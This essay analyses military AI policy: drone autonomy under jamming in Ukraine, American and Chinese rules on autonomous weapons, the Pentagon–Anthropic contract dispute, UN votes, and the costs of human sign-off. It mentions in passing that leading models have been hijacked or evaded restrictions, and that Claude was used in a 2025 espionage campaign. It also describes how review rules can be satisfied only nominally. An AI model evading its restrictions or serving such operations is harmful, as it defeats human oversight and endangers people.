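The pilot has the most difficulty near the target, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a jammer sits beside a tank 10 kilometers from the pilot and both transmit with equal power, a drone halfway between them receives both signals equally strongly. When the drone is 500 meters from the tank, the pilot is 19 times as far away as the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 361 times (19²) as strong. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the pilot, but the jammer's advantage still grows as the drone approaches.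 Hills and trees also start to block the drone's video as it descends. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 meters, and without guidance it will probably miss.

Terminal guidance fills this gap. The pilot marks the tank on his screen while he still has a picture. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers toward it without a link. The simplest versions track only the shapes and contrasts the pilot marked and cannot recognize a tank. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Manufacturers have an interest in high figures, but even half that gain would greatly help an army short of drones.

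Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russian units began using large numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fiber, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, but the spool adds weight and limits range, and the fiber can snag. Russia's early and heavy use of these drones suggests that its commanders wanted anything that could get past jamming, and were content to keep the pilot in control when a cable was enough.

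### What the wreckage shows

The Lancet, made by a company in Russia's Kalashnikov group, is among the best-documented Russian drones with onboard targeting. Video from the front shows its software drawing a box around a target and keeping the box on it. People who took captured Lancets apart found a Jetson TX2, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, well suited to analyzing images.

The V2U appears to go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its examination of the drone, which it said could search for and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer combined a Chinese circuit board with a newer Nvidia processor. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, and the agency concluded that it navigated mainly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The same month, a Ukrainian general reported a similar processor and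 a thermal camera in a modified Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities.

Wreckage shows what a drone carried more reliably than what it did. A drone can use a camera and a fast processor to navigate, to follow a target that a pilot has marked, or to pick a target itself. Even if investigators recover software that recognizes vehicles, they may not be able to tell whether the crew had switched it on. Ukraine also has a reason to stress foreign parts and alarming abilities, because it wants tighter sanctions. Neither army publishes how many of its drones carry such software or how often crews use it, so there is no reliable figure for deployment in 2026.

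Ukraine has taken much the same steps. By 2025 several Ukrainian companies were selling modules that take over a drone for its last few hundred meters. In 2023 the Ukrainian developer Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had attacked targets without a human operator, though only on a small scale. If that is accurate, a democracy fighting for survival let software choose targets about two years before Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U. Because both armies face the same jamming and have responded in similar ways, the spread of autonomy on the Russian side is poor evidence of a specifically Russian, or authoritarian, attitude to human control.

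The two armies differ more clearly in whom they attack. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had committed murder as a crime against humanity by repeatedly attacking civilians. The pilots could see their targets through their cameras, and a person approved every attack. Better human control of the drones would only have helped the pilots hit the cyclists and ambulances they were aiming at.

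### From steering to choosing

A drone with terminal guidance makes very few decisions, because the pilot has already seen the target and chosen to attack it, and the software has perhaps 18 seconds to steer. The software can still fail, for instance by switching from a tank to a passing car. It also removes the pilot's last chance to call off the attack if a child runs into the road, although jamming would have removed that chance anyway. Russia's list of ways to reduce risk includes continuous monitoring and emergency termination by the operator, and neither is possible once the link is lost.

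Searching for a target is a much bigger step, because the machine may find something that no person has looked at. Suppose that software recognizes 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a sector at the front with 95 military trucks and five civilian vehicles, it would flag, on average, about 86 trucks and 0.25 civilian vehicles. In a town behind the front with five military trucks and 95 civilian vehicles, it would flag 4.5 trucks and 4.75 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. The software is equally accurate in both places, so the danger in the town comes from the officer's decision to send it there.

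Wider decisions, such as which town to attack, whether to start an offensive or whether to strike a nuclear base, are much further from being handed to machines. Jamming breaks the link between a pilot and a drone but not the one between a general and his staff, so it gives commanders no reason to delegate these decisions. A drone's mistake is also easier to recover from, since picking the wrong truck uses up one cheap weapon and the crew can launch another. Soviet planners kept an officer in the bunker even though they had a much stronger reason to delegate, because an attack could have killed everyone entitled to order retaliation.

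## What each side permits its AI to do

The Soviet designers of Perimeter, the PLA's newspaper writers and American officials all wanted military systems that obey, so any difference in how great powers use AI is more likely to lie in what they order it to do. American limits are looser than people usually assume when they compare the United States with China, and during 2026 the Pentagon set out to abolish one kind of limit.

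### What American rules require of a weapon

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Defense Department policy revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It neither bans weapons that pick their own targets nor requires a person to approve each shot. An officer might meet the standard by deciding where a drone swarm may fly, what it may attack and for how long, without seeing any of the targets.

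The directive mostly adds procedure. Senior officials have to approve such a weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it, and testers have to show that it works in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals if the military need is urgent. Some weapons never need those approvals, including systems that choose their own targets under human supervision to defend a base or a ship against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber operations, so an AI that breaks into foreign networks does not count as an autonomous weapon under its rules, however little supervision it has.

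The directive is department policy, not law, so a defense secretary could rewrite it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that American agencies have spent billions of dollars on military and intelligence AI, partly to develop weapons that could work with less human control.

### The fight over "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from forbidding any legal use. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic's ordinary terms, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, were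 much broader. They forbade customers to design weapons with Claude or to track anyone's location without consent, whatever the person's nationality.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon how to use its missiles. Amodei refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

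Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had explained the department's position to reporters shortly before the break. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* quotes him as saying "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications" and would not let a supplier write them. He argued that it would be undemocratic for one company to add its own policies, because Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations.

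Michael has a point about authority. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers, and an officer who relies on a model in a war needs to know that it will not stop working because its maker dislikes the war. But his position leaves the law as the only outside limit, and the law has gaps. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and his own department can change the regulations he mentioned. American agencies can also buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI could combine millions of these records to show where people go and whom they meet. Most people would call that mass surveillance, even though every step might be lawful.

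A supplier's limits are hard to enforce anyway. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and Anthropic reportedly asked afterward how they had used it. A company that has to ask how its model was used cannot reliably stop a forbidden use as it happens, unless the model itself refuses. Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's question was reasonable, because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and its makers could help the military use it safely. She saw the threat to blacklist the company as a power struggle, not a response to a real security problem.

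The courts have so far sided mostly with the Pentagon. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled for it two to one, and the majority found "ample support" for labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. A Chinese general could easily share this worry that a system might be loyal to its supplier rather than its commander.

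Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

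Even if the ruling survives, it does not require Anthropic to build anything the company objects to. An American company can refuse and then sue if it loses the government's business, which a Chinese company could not safely do.

One company's refusal matters less when others are willing. In February, Claude was the only leading language model with permission to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. By August, officials said, other companies' models had replaced it in nearly all the military systems that had used it, including Maven, which analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. Those companies presumably accepted some version of Hegseth's wording. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, accepted lawful use as the standard and said that its contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous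 weapons. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much such clauses add to existing law. Companies also change their limits. Google pulled out of Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but by 2025 it was again selling AI to the military.

The Pentagon never broke with Anthropic completely. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them to wait. The NSA kept using Mythos, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to search for weak points in foreign networks. Anthropic's two restrictions did not affect this work because they cover only killing without human control and spying on Americans. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought bitterly over those restrictions, but they apparently had no dispute about breaking into Chinese computers.

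### What China says it will not build

China has a declared position on autonomous weapons, but it rules out very little. In papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
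- It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

The 2022 paper accepts other autonomous weapons if they stay under human control and follow the laws of war.

Read literally, China's definition makes a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. Suppose a PLA brigade releases drones to hunt enemy soldiers for an hour with nobody watching. If an officer can call them back, they lack the third feature and the definition does not cover them. It also would not cover them if their software stayed the same throughout the flight. The definition covers only weapons that their owners can neither aim nor stop, which no commander would want. China is therefore mostly promising to avoid losing control of its weapons, and it leaves open nearly every use of force that a controllable weapon allows.

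The American directive also permits a great deal, but it binds American forces and names the officials who must approve a weapon. The Chinese definition is a negotiating position. If the Central Military Commission has issued an equivalent order to the PLA, the order has not been published.

China has been just as cautious at the international summits on responsible military AI. It endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint that about 60 countries supported in Seoul the next year. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the final declaration, which, like the two earlier texts, was not binding.

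At the United Nations, the American record in late 2025 looks worse than the Chinese one. Three resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in December bear on military AI. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the totals and the names of the countries that opposed them:

| Subject of the resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
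|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |

China had also abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre records, in 2024. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but reversed its position a year later, when its delegation objected that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology," according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The reversal was only partial, because Washington had already opposed binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) names it as the main opponent of a mandate for treaty negotiations in the 2024 resolution on autonomous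 weapons.

These votes are weak evidence of what either military does. The resolution on nuclear command demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France voted against it alongside the United States, although the three had jointly promised in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their votes better reflect their view of the General Assembly writing rules for nuclear powers. China also risked little with its softer votes, since none of the resolutions would have stopped a PLA program. Abstaining also lets Beijing avoid both a commitment and the blame for blocking one.

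The Geneva talks matter more because they could produce a treaty. They are held under a weapons convention with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. In November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed the military powers, especially Russia but also the United States.

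An observer in Beijing could conclude from this that America is the unrestricted rival. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing its use to direct strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Chinese officers who want fewer limits on their own AI can point to Maven, just as Americans point to the PLA.

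### Agreements that nobody has written down

The clearest shared limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement did not mention early warning, target selection or any other system that might shape the decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at least by the American account. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the agreement forbids AI to be autonomous in *major* military actions. Under the first version, a ship's defenses could not shoot down a missile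 without human involvement, while under the second alone, a drone could attack a truck by itself, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action.

"Involved" is vague too. It could describe an officer who approves each target or one who only switches the system on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements that followed the talks. In China's account of the meeting, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control," which matches Xi's earlier speeches and PLA Daily's statement that commanders have the final say. So Beijing may have agreed to something new, or Bessent may have given a more concrete meaning to a phrase Chinese officials often use.

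The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had asked for the same thing at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs on AI. By November the stated American position had moved toward the Chinese one, but American practice had not obviously changed, since Hegseth's order on lawful use remained in place and the department had issued no new directive after the agreement.

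Specialists from both countries have suggested how to make such promises more exact. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two proposals from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, because the victim might be unable to tell whether an attack was ordered or resulted from a malfunction. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two governments cannot use the same words for very different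 amounts of autonomy. After Shenzhen, the shared definition looks like the most urgent of the proposals. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of them.

Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. If one side's defensive program reacted to suspicious traffic and the other side's program treated the reaction as an attack, officers could call to explain that nobody had ordered the reaction. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, and she thinks no Chinese official wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Central control makes an unauthorized Chinese attack less likely, but it would also make it harder for a Chinese officer to tell the other side that an attack was unauthorized.

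Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. But he sees broad agreement that people should control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. In a lecture at Tsinghua, he raised the idea of a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

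All of these ideas are hard to verify. Inspectors and satellites can count missile silos, but a foreign government can't see whether a person approved a drone's target, and an army could turn off the approval requirement a minute after an inspector left. A shared log of approvals would help only if neither side could forge it, and it would reveal how each side fights. For the near future, each government would have to rely on its spies, on accidents that become public and on its judgment of what the other side's leaders want. On that last basis, the nuclear promise is much easier to believe than a promise about drones, because both leaders want to keep the nuclear decision for themselves.

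### Six uses of AI compared

The table below lists who sets and enforces the limits on each side. "Evidence" refers to how much outsiders know about the limits, not how good the limits are.

| Use | United States | China | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | The president and Congress set policy; the chain of command enforces it | Xi and the Central Military Commission do both | Good on declared policy, poor on the software behind warnings |
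| Lethal targeting | The Pentagon and the laws of war set limits; commanders, military lawyers and Congress can enforce them | The commission sets limits; commanders and party committees enforce them | American rules are public, practice less so; no detailed Chinese rule is public |
| Foreign hacking | The president and agency heads set limits; agency lawyers and congressional committees review them in secret | Party leaders, the PLA and the Ministry of State Security set limits; enforcement over contractors looks weak | American rules are mostly classified; Chinese evidence comes from exposed operations |
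| Influence operations | Law protects American audiences; military and intelligence chiefs decide on foreign ones | The party decides on both | Fair for China, patchy for the United States |
| Domestic surveillance | The Constitution and Congress set limits; courts can enforce them, and suppliers can refuse | The party sets limits; no independent body can enforce them | Good for both |
| Intelligence analysis | Law limits the use of Americans' data; agencies set the rest | Secrecy rules and party ideology; superiors enforce both | Poor for both |

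The two sides differ most in domestic surveillance. American law has a loophole for purchased data, and agencies have broken the rules before, but a citizen can sue, a judge can stop a program and a newspaper can expose it. A Chinese court would not stop a state security bureau from using AI to follow dissidents. The common view that a rival's AI would run unrestricted is right about domestic surveillance, but because of these differences in outside checks, not because of how well the models follow instructions.

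The two sides differ less on influence operations, and mainly in how they treat their own populations. American law forbids covert action meant to influence politics or public opinion in the United States, and nothing comparable protects a Chinese audience from the party. The PLA has openly sought deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon doing the same for use in an American state. Abroad, the two are more alike. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had run fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, where people were dying of the disease. The officials who approved that campaign are unlikely to have objected to an AI writing the posts.

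Outsiders can see less difference between American and Chinese hacking than either government admits. Both countries break into foreign networks to spy and to look for weaknesses they could exploit in a war, although the Chinese campaigns are better documented. The two differ more on commercial secrets. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised not to steal them for the benefit of their own companies, and American officials have repeatedly accused China of breaking that promise. Chinese contractors sometimes hack first and look for a buyer afterward, which an American contractor could not legally do. But in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, human operators still approved the main steps, even though they gave the AI wide permissions.

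The American directive permits autonomous weapons after a review, and the Chinese definition permits nearly any that an officer can stop, so the public evidence does not support the claim that American rules on lethal targeting are strict and Chinese rules are absent. Both armies are buying software that finds and identifies targets, and the Russian and Ukrainian drone programs suggest that jamming will push them toward more autonomy regardless of their diplomatic positions. The two armies might still differ greatly in how carefully they protect civilians, but this is hard to judge because the PLA has not fought a war recently. American law gives a captain better grounds than Chinese law does to refuse an unlawful order, and an American court-martial could in principle hear his case. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often such protections work when an AI has proposed the target.

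The United States and China show little sign of differing over nuclear launch. In intelligence analysis, the limits on each side have little to do with what a rival should fear. An American analyst may face restrictions on searching citizens' emails, and a Chinese analyst may face pressure to write what the party believes, but neither limit protects foreigners.

The idea that rivals differ more in what they permit their AI to do than in how well it is aligned holds best for what each state does to its own people. It is much weaker for what they do to each other, which is what American officials have in mind when they ask about China. Alignment differs too, though differences in alignment and in permitted actions are hard to compare. The best Chinese open models of mid-2026 were easier to hijack than the best closed American ones, but the gap was shrinking, and both countries' models have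 evaded restrictions.

A more lasting difference may be who can change a limit. Hegseth widened the Pentagon's permissions within weeks, but a court reviewed his treatment of Anthropic, reporters covered the dispute, and Congress could still write the company's two restrictions into law. Xi could impose a stricter rule on the PLA faster than any American president could on the Pentagon, and could drop it just as fast without announcing it.

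### What a limit costs a defender

Officials who call limits a handicap seldom say which ones they mean. Human sign-off can be expensive, and it is possible to estimate how expensive. Suppose that an AI guards a military network and proposes 1,000 defensive actions an hour, such as disconnecting a laptop or blocking an address. An officer needs three minutes to review each one:

1,000 actions × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours of review for every hour of operation

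Fifty officers must therefore work at once. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 8,400 hours of work, or 210 officers at 40 hours each, without allowing for leave. Even this is too few, because the proposals will not arrive at an even pace. If they arrive at random, 50 officers with no slack will fall further and further behind. With 57 officers, by the usual formula for queues, roughly one proposal in five would still have to wait for a free officer. An attacker who knows about the rule can also double the number of officers the defender needs by setting off another 1,000 false alarms an hour.

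Paying for more officers would not shorten the three-minute review. Michael asked what the Pentagon should do if China launches a hypersonic missile and the defenders have 90 seconds to shoot it down. The review takes twice that long, so a rule that a person must approve each shot would be a handicap against this kind of attack.

It is not clear that anyone was asking for such a rule. The American directive already allows supervised defenses to fire at missiles by themselves, and warships have had automatic modes for this since the Cold War. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons without ultimate human oversight, and an interceptor that destroys a missile under a crew's supervision does not obviously fit that description. Michael's example is more useful as an argument about who should decide such borderline cases than as evidence that Anthropic's limit would have led to deaths.

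A government can also follow a sign-off rule formally while the rule loses most of its value. If three officers had to approve all 1,000 actions, each would have about 11 seconds per action, enough to click a button but not to understand the proposal. Their government could still truthfully say that a human was involved in every decision. This is a practical reason to want Jiang's shared definition before relying on the Shenzhen agreement.

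The unit needs far fewer officers if it sorts the actions first. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 affect only the defender's own machines and are easy to undo. An officer can authorize that whole class in advance and check a sample the next day. The other 50, such as shutting down a hospital's server or entering somebody else's network, need 150 minutes of review an hour. That occupies two and a half officers on average, so a team of four could handle most hours without a long queue. Sisson's proposal also requires little review time, because attacks on another country's nuclear command or power grid are rare. Planners usually prepare them long in advance, and a few minutes' delay is trivial compared with the danger of starting a war by mistake.

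Whether to require human approval is harder to decide for fast attacks during a war. If an AI could stop an enemy's missile launches by breaking into the launch network at the last moment, a city might be destroyed while it waited for a person's approval. But an unauthorized intrusion into that network is more likely than one into any other to look like the start of a nuclear attack. A government would need to be very sure of its AI to accept that risk, and none has published evidence that would justify such confidence.

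Other limits add no step to the defender's work. If the law forbids the military to track citizens' movements, the AI that guards its network blocks addresses just as quickly. The same is true of bans on deepfakes aimed at voters, on scoring people by their political opinions and on letting a program launch nuclear weapons. An official who wants to drop one of these limits because China moves fast has to explain what the limit slows down.

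A ban on domestic surveillance can hinder defense against foreign hackers if Congress writes it too broadly. The Volt Typhoon hackers hid their traffic by sending it through routers in American homes and small offices, so a rule against examining any domestic traffic would help them. A narrower rule could let defenders look for malicious connections but forbid them to build files on the people who own the routers.

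China may also gain something by watching its own population without limits, such as catching more foreign spies, though this surveillance would not help shoot down a missile any sooner. If the United States considered doing the same, it would have to weigh any such gain against the harm to Americans.
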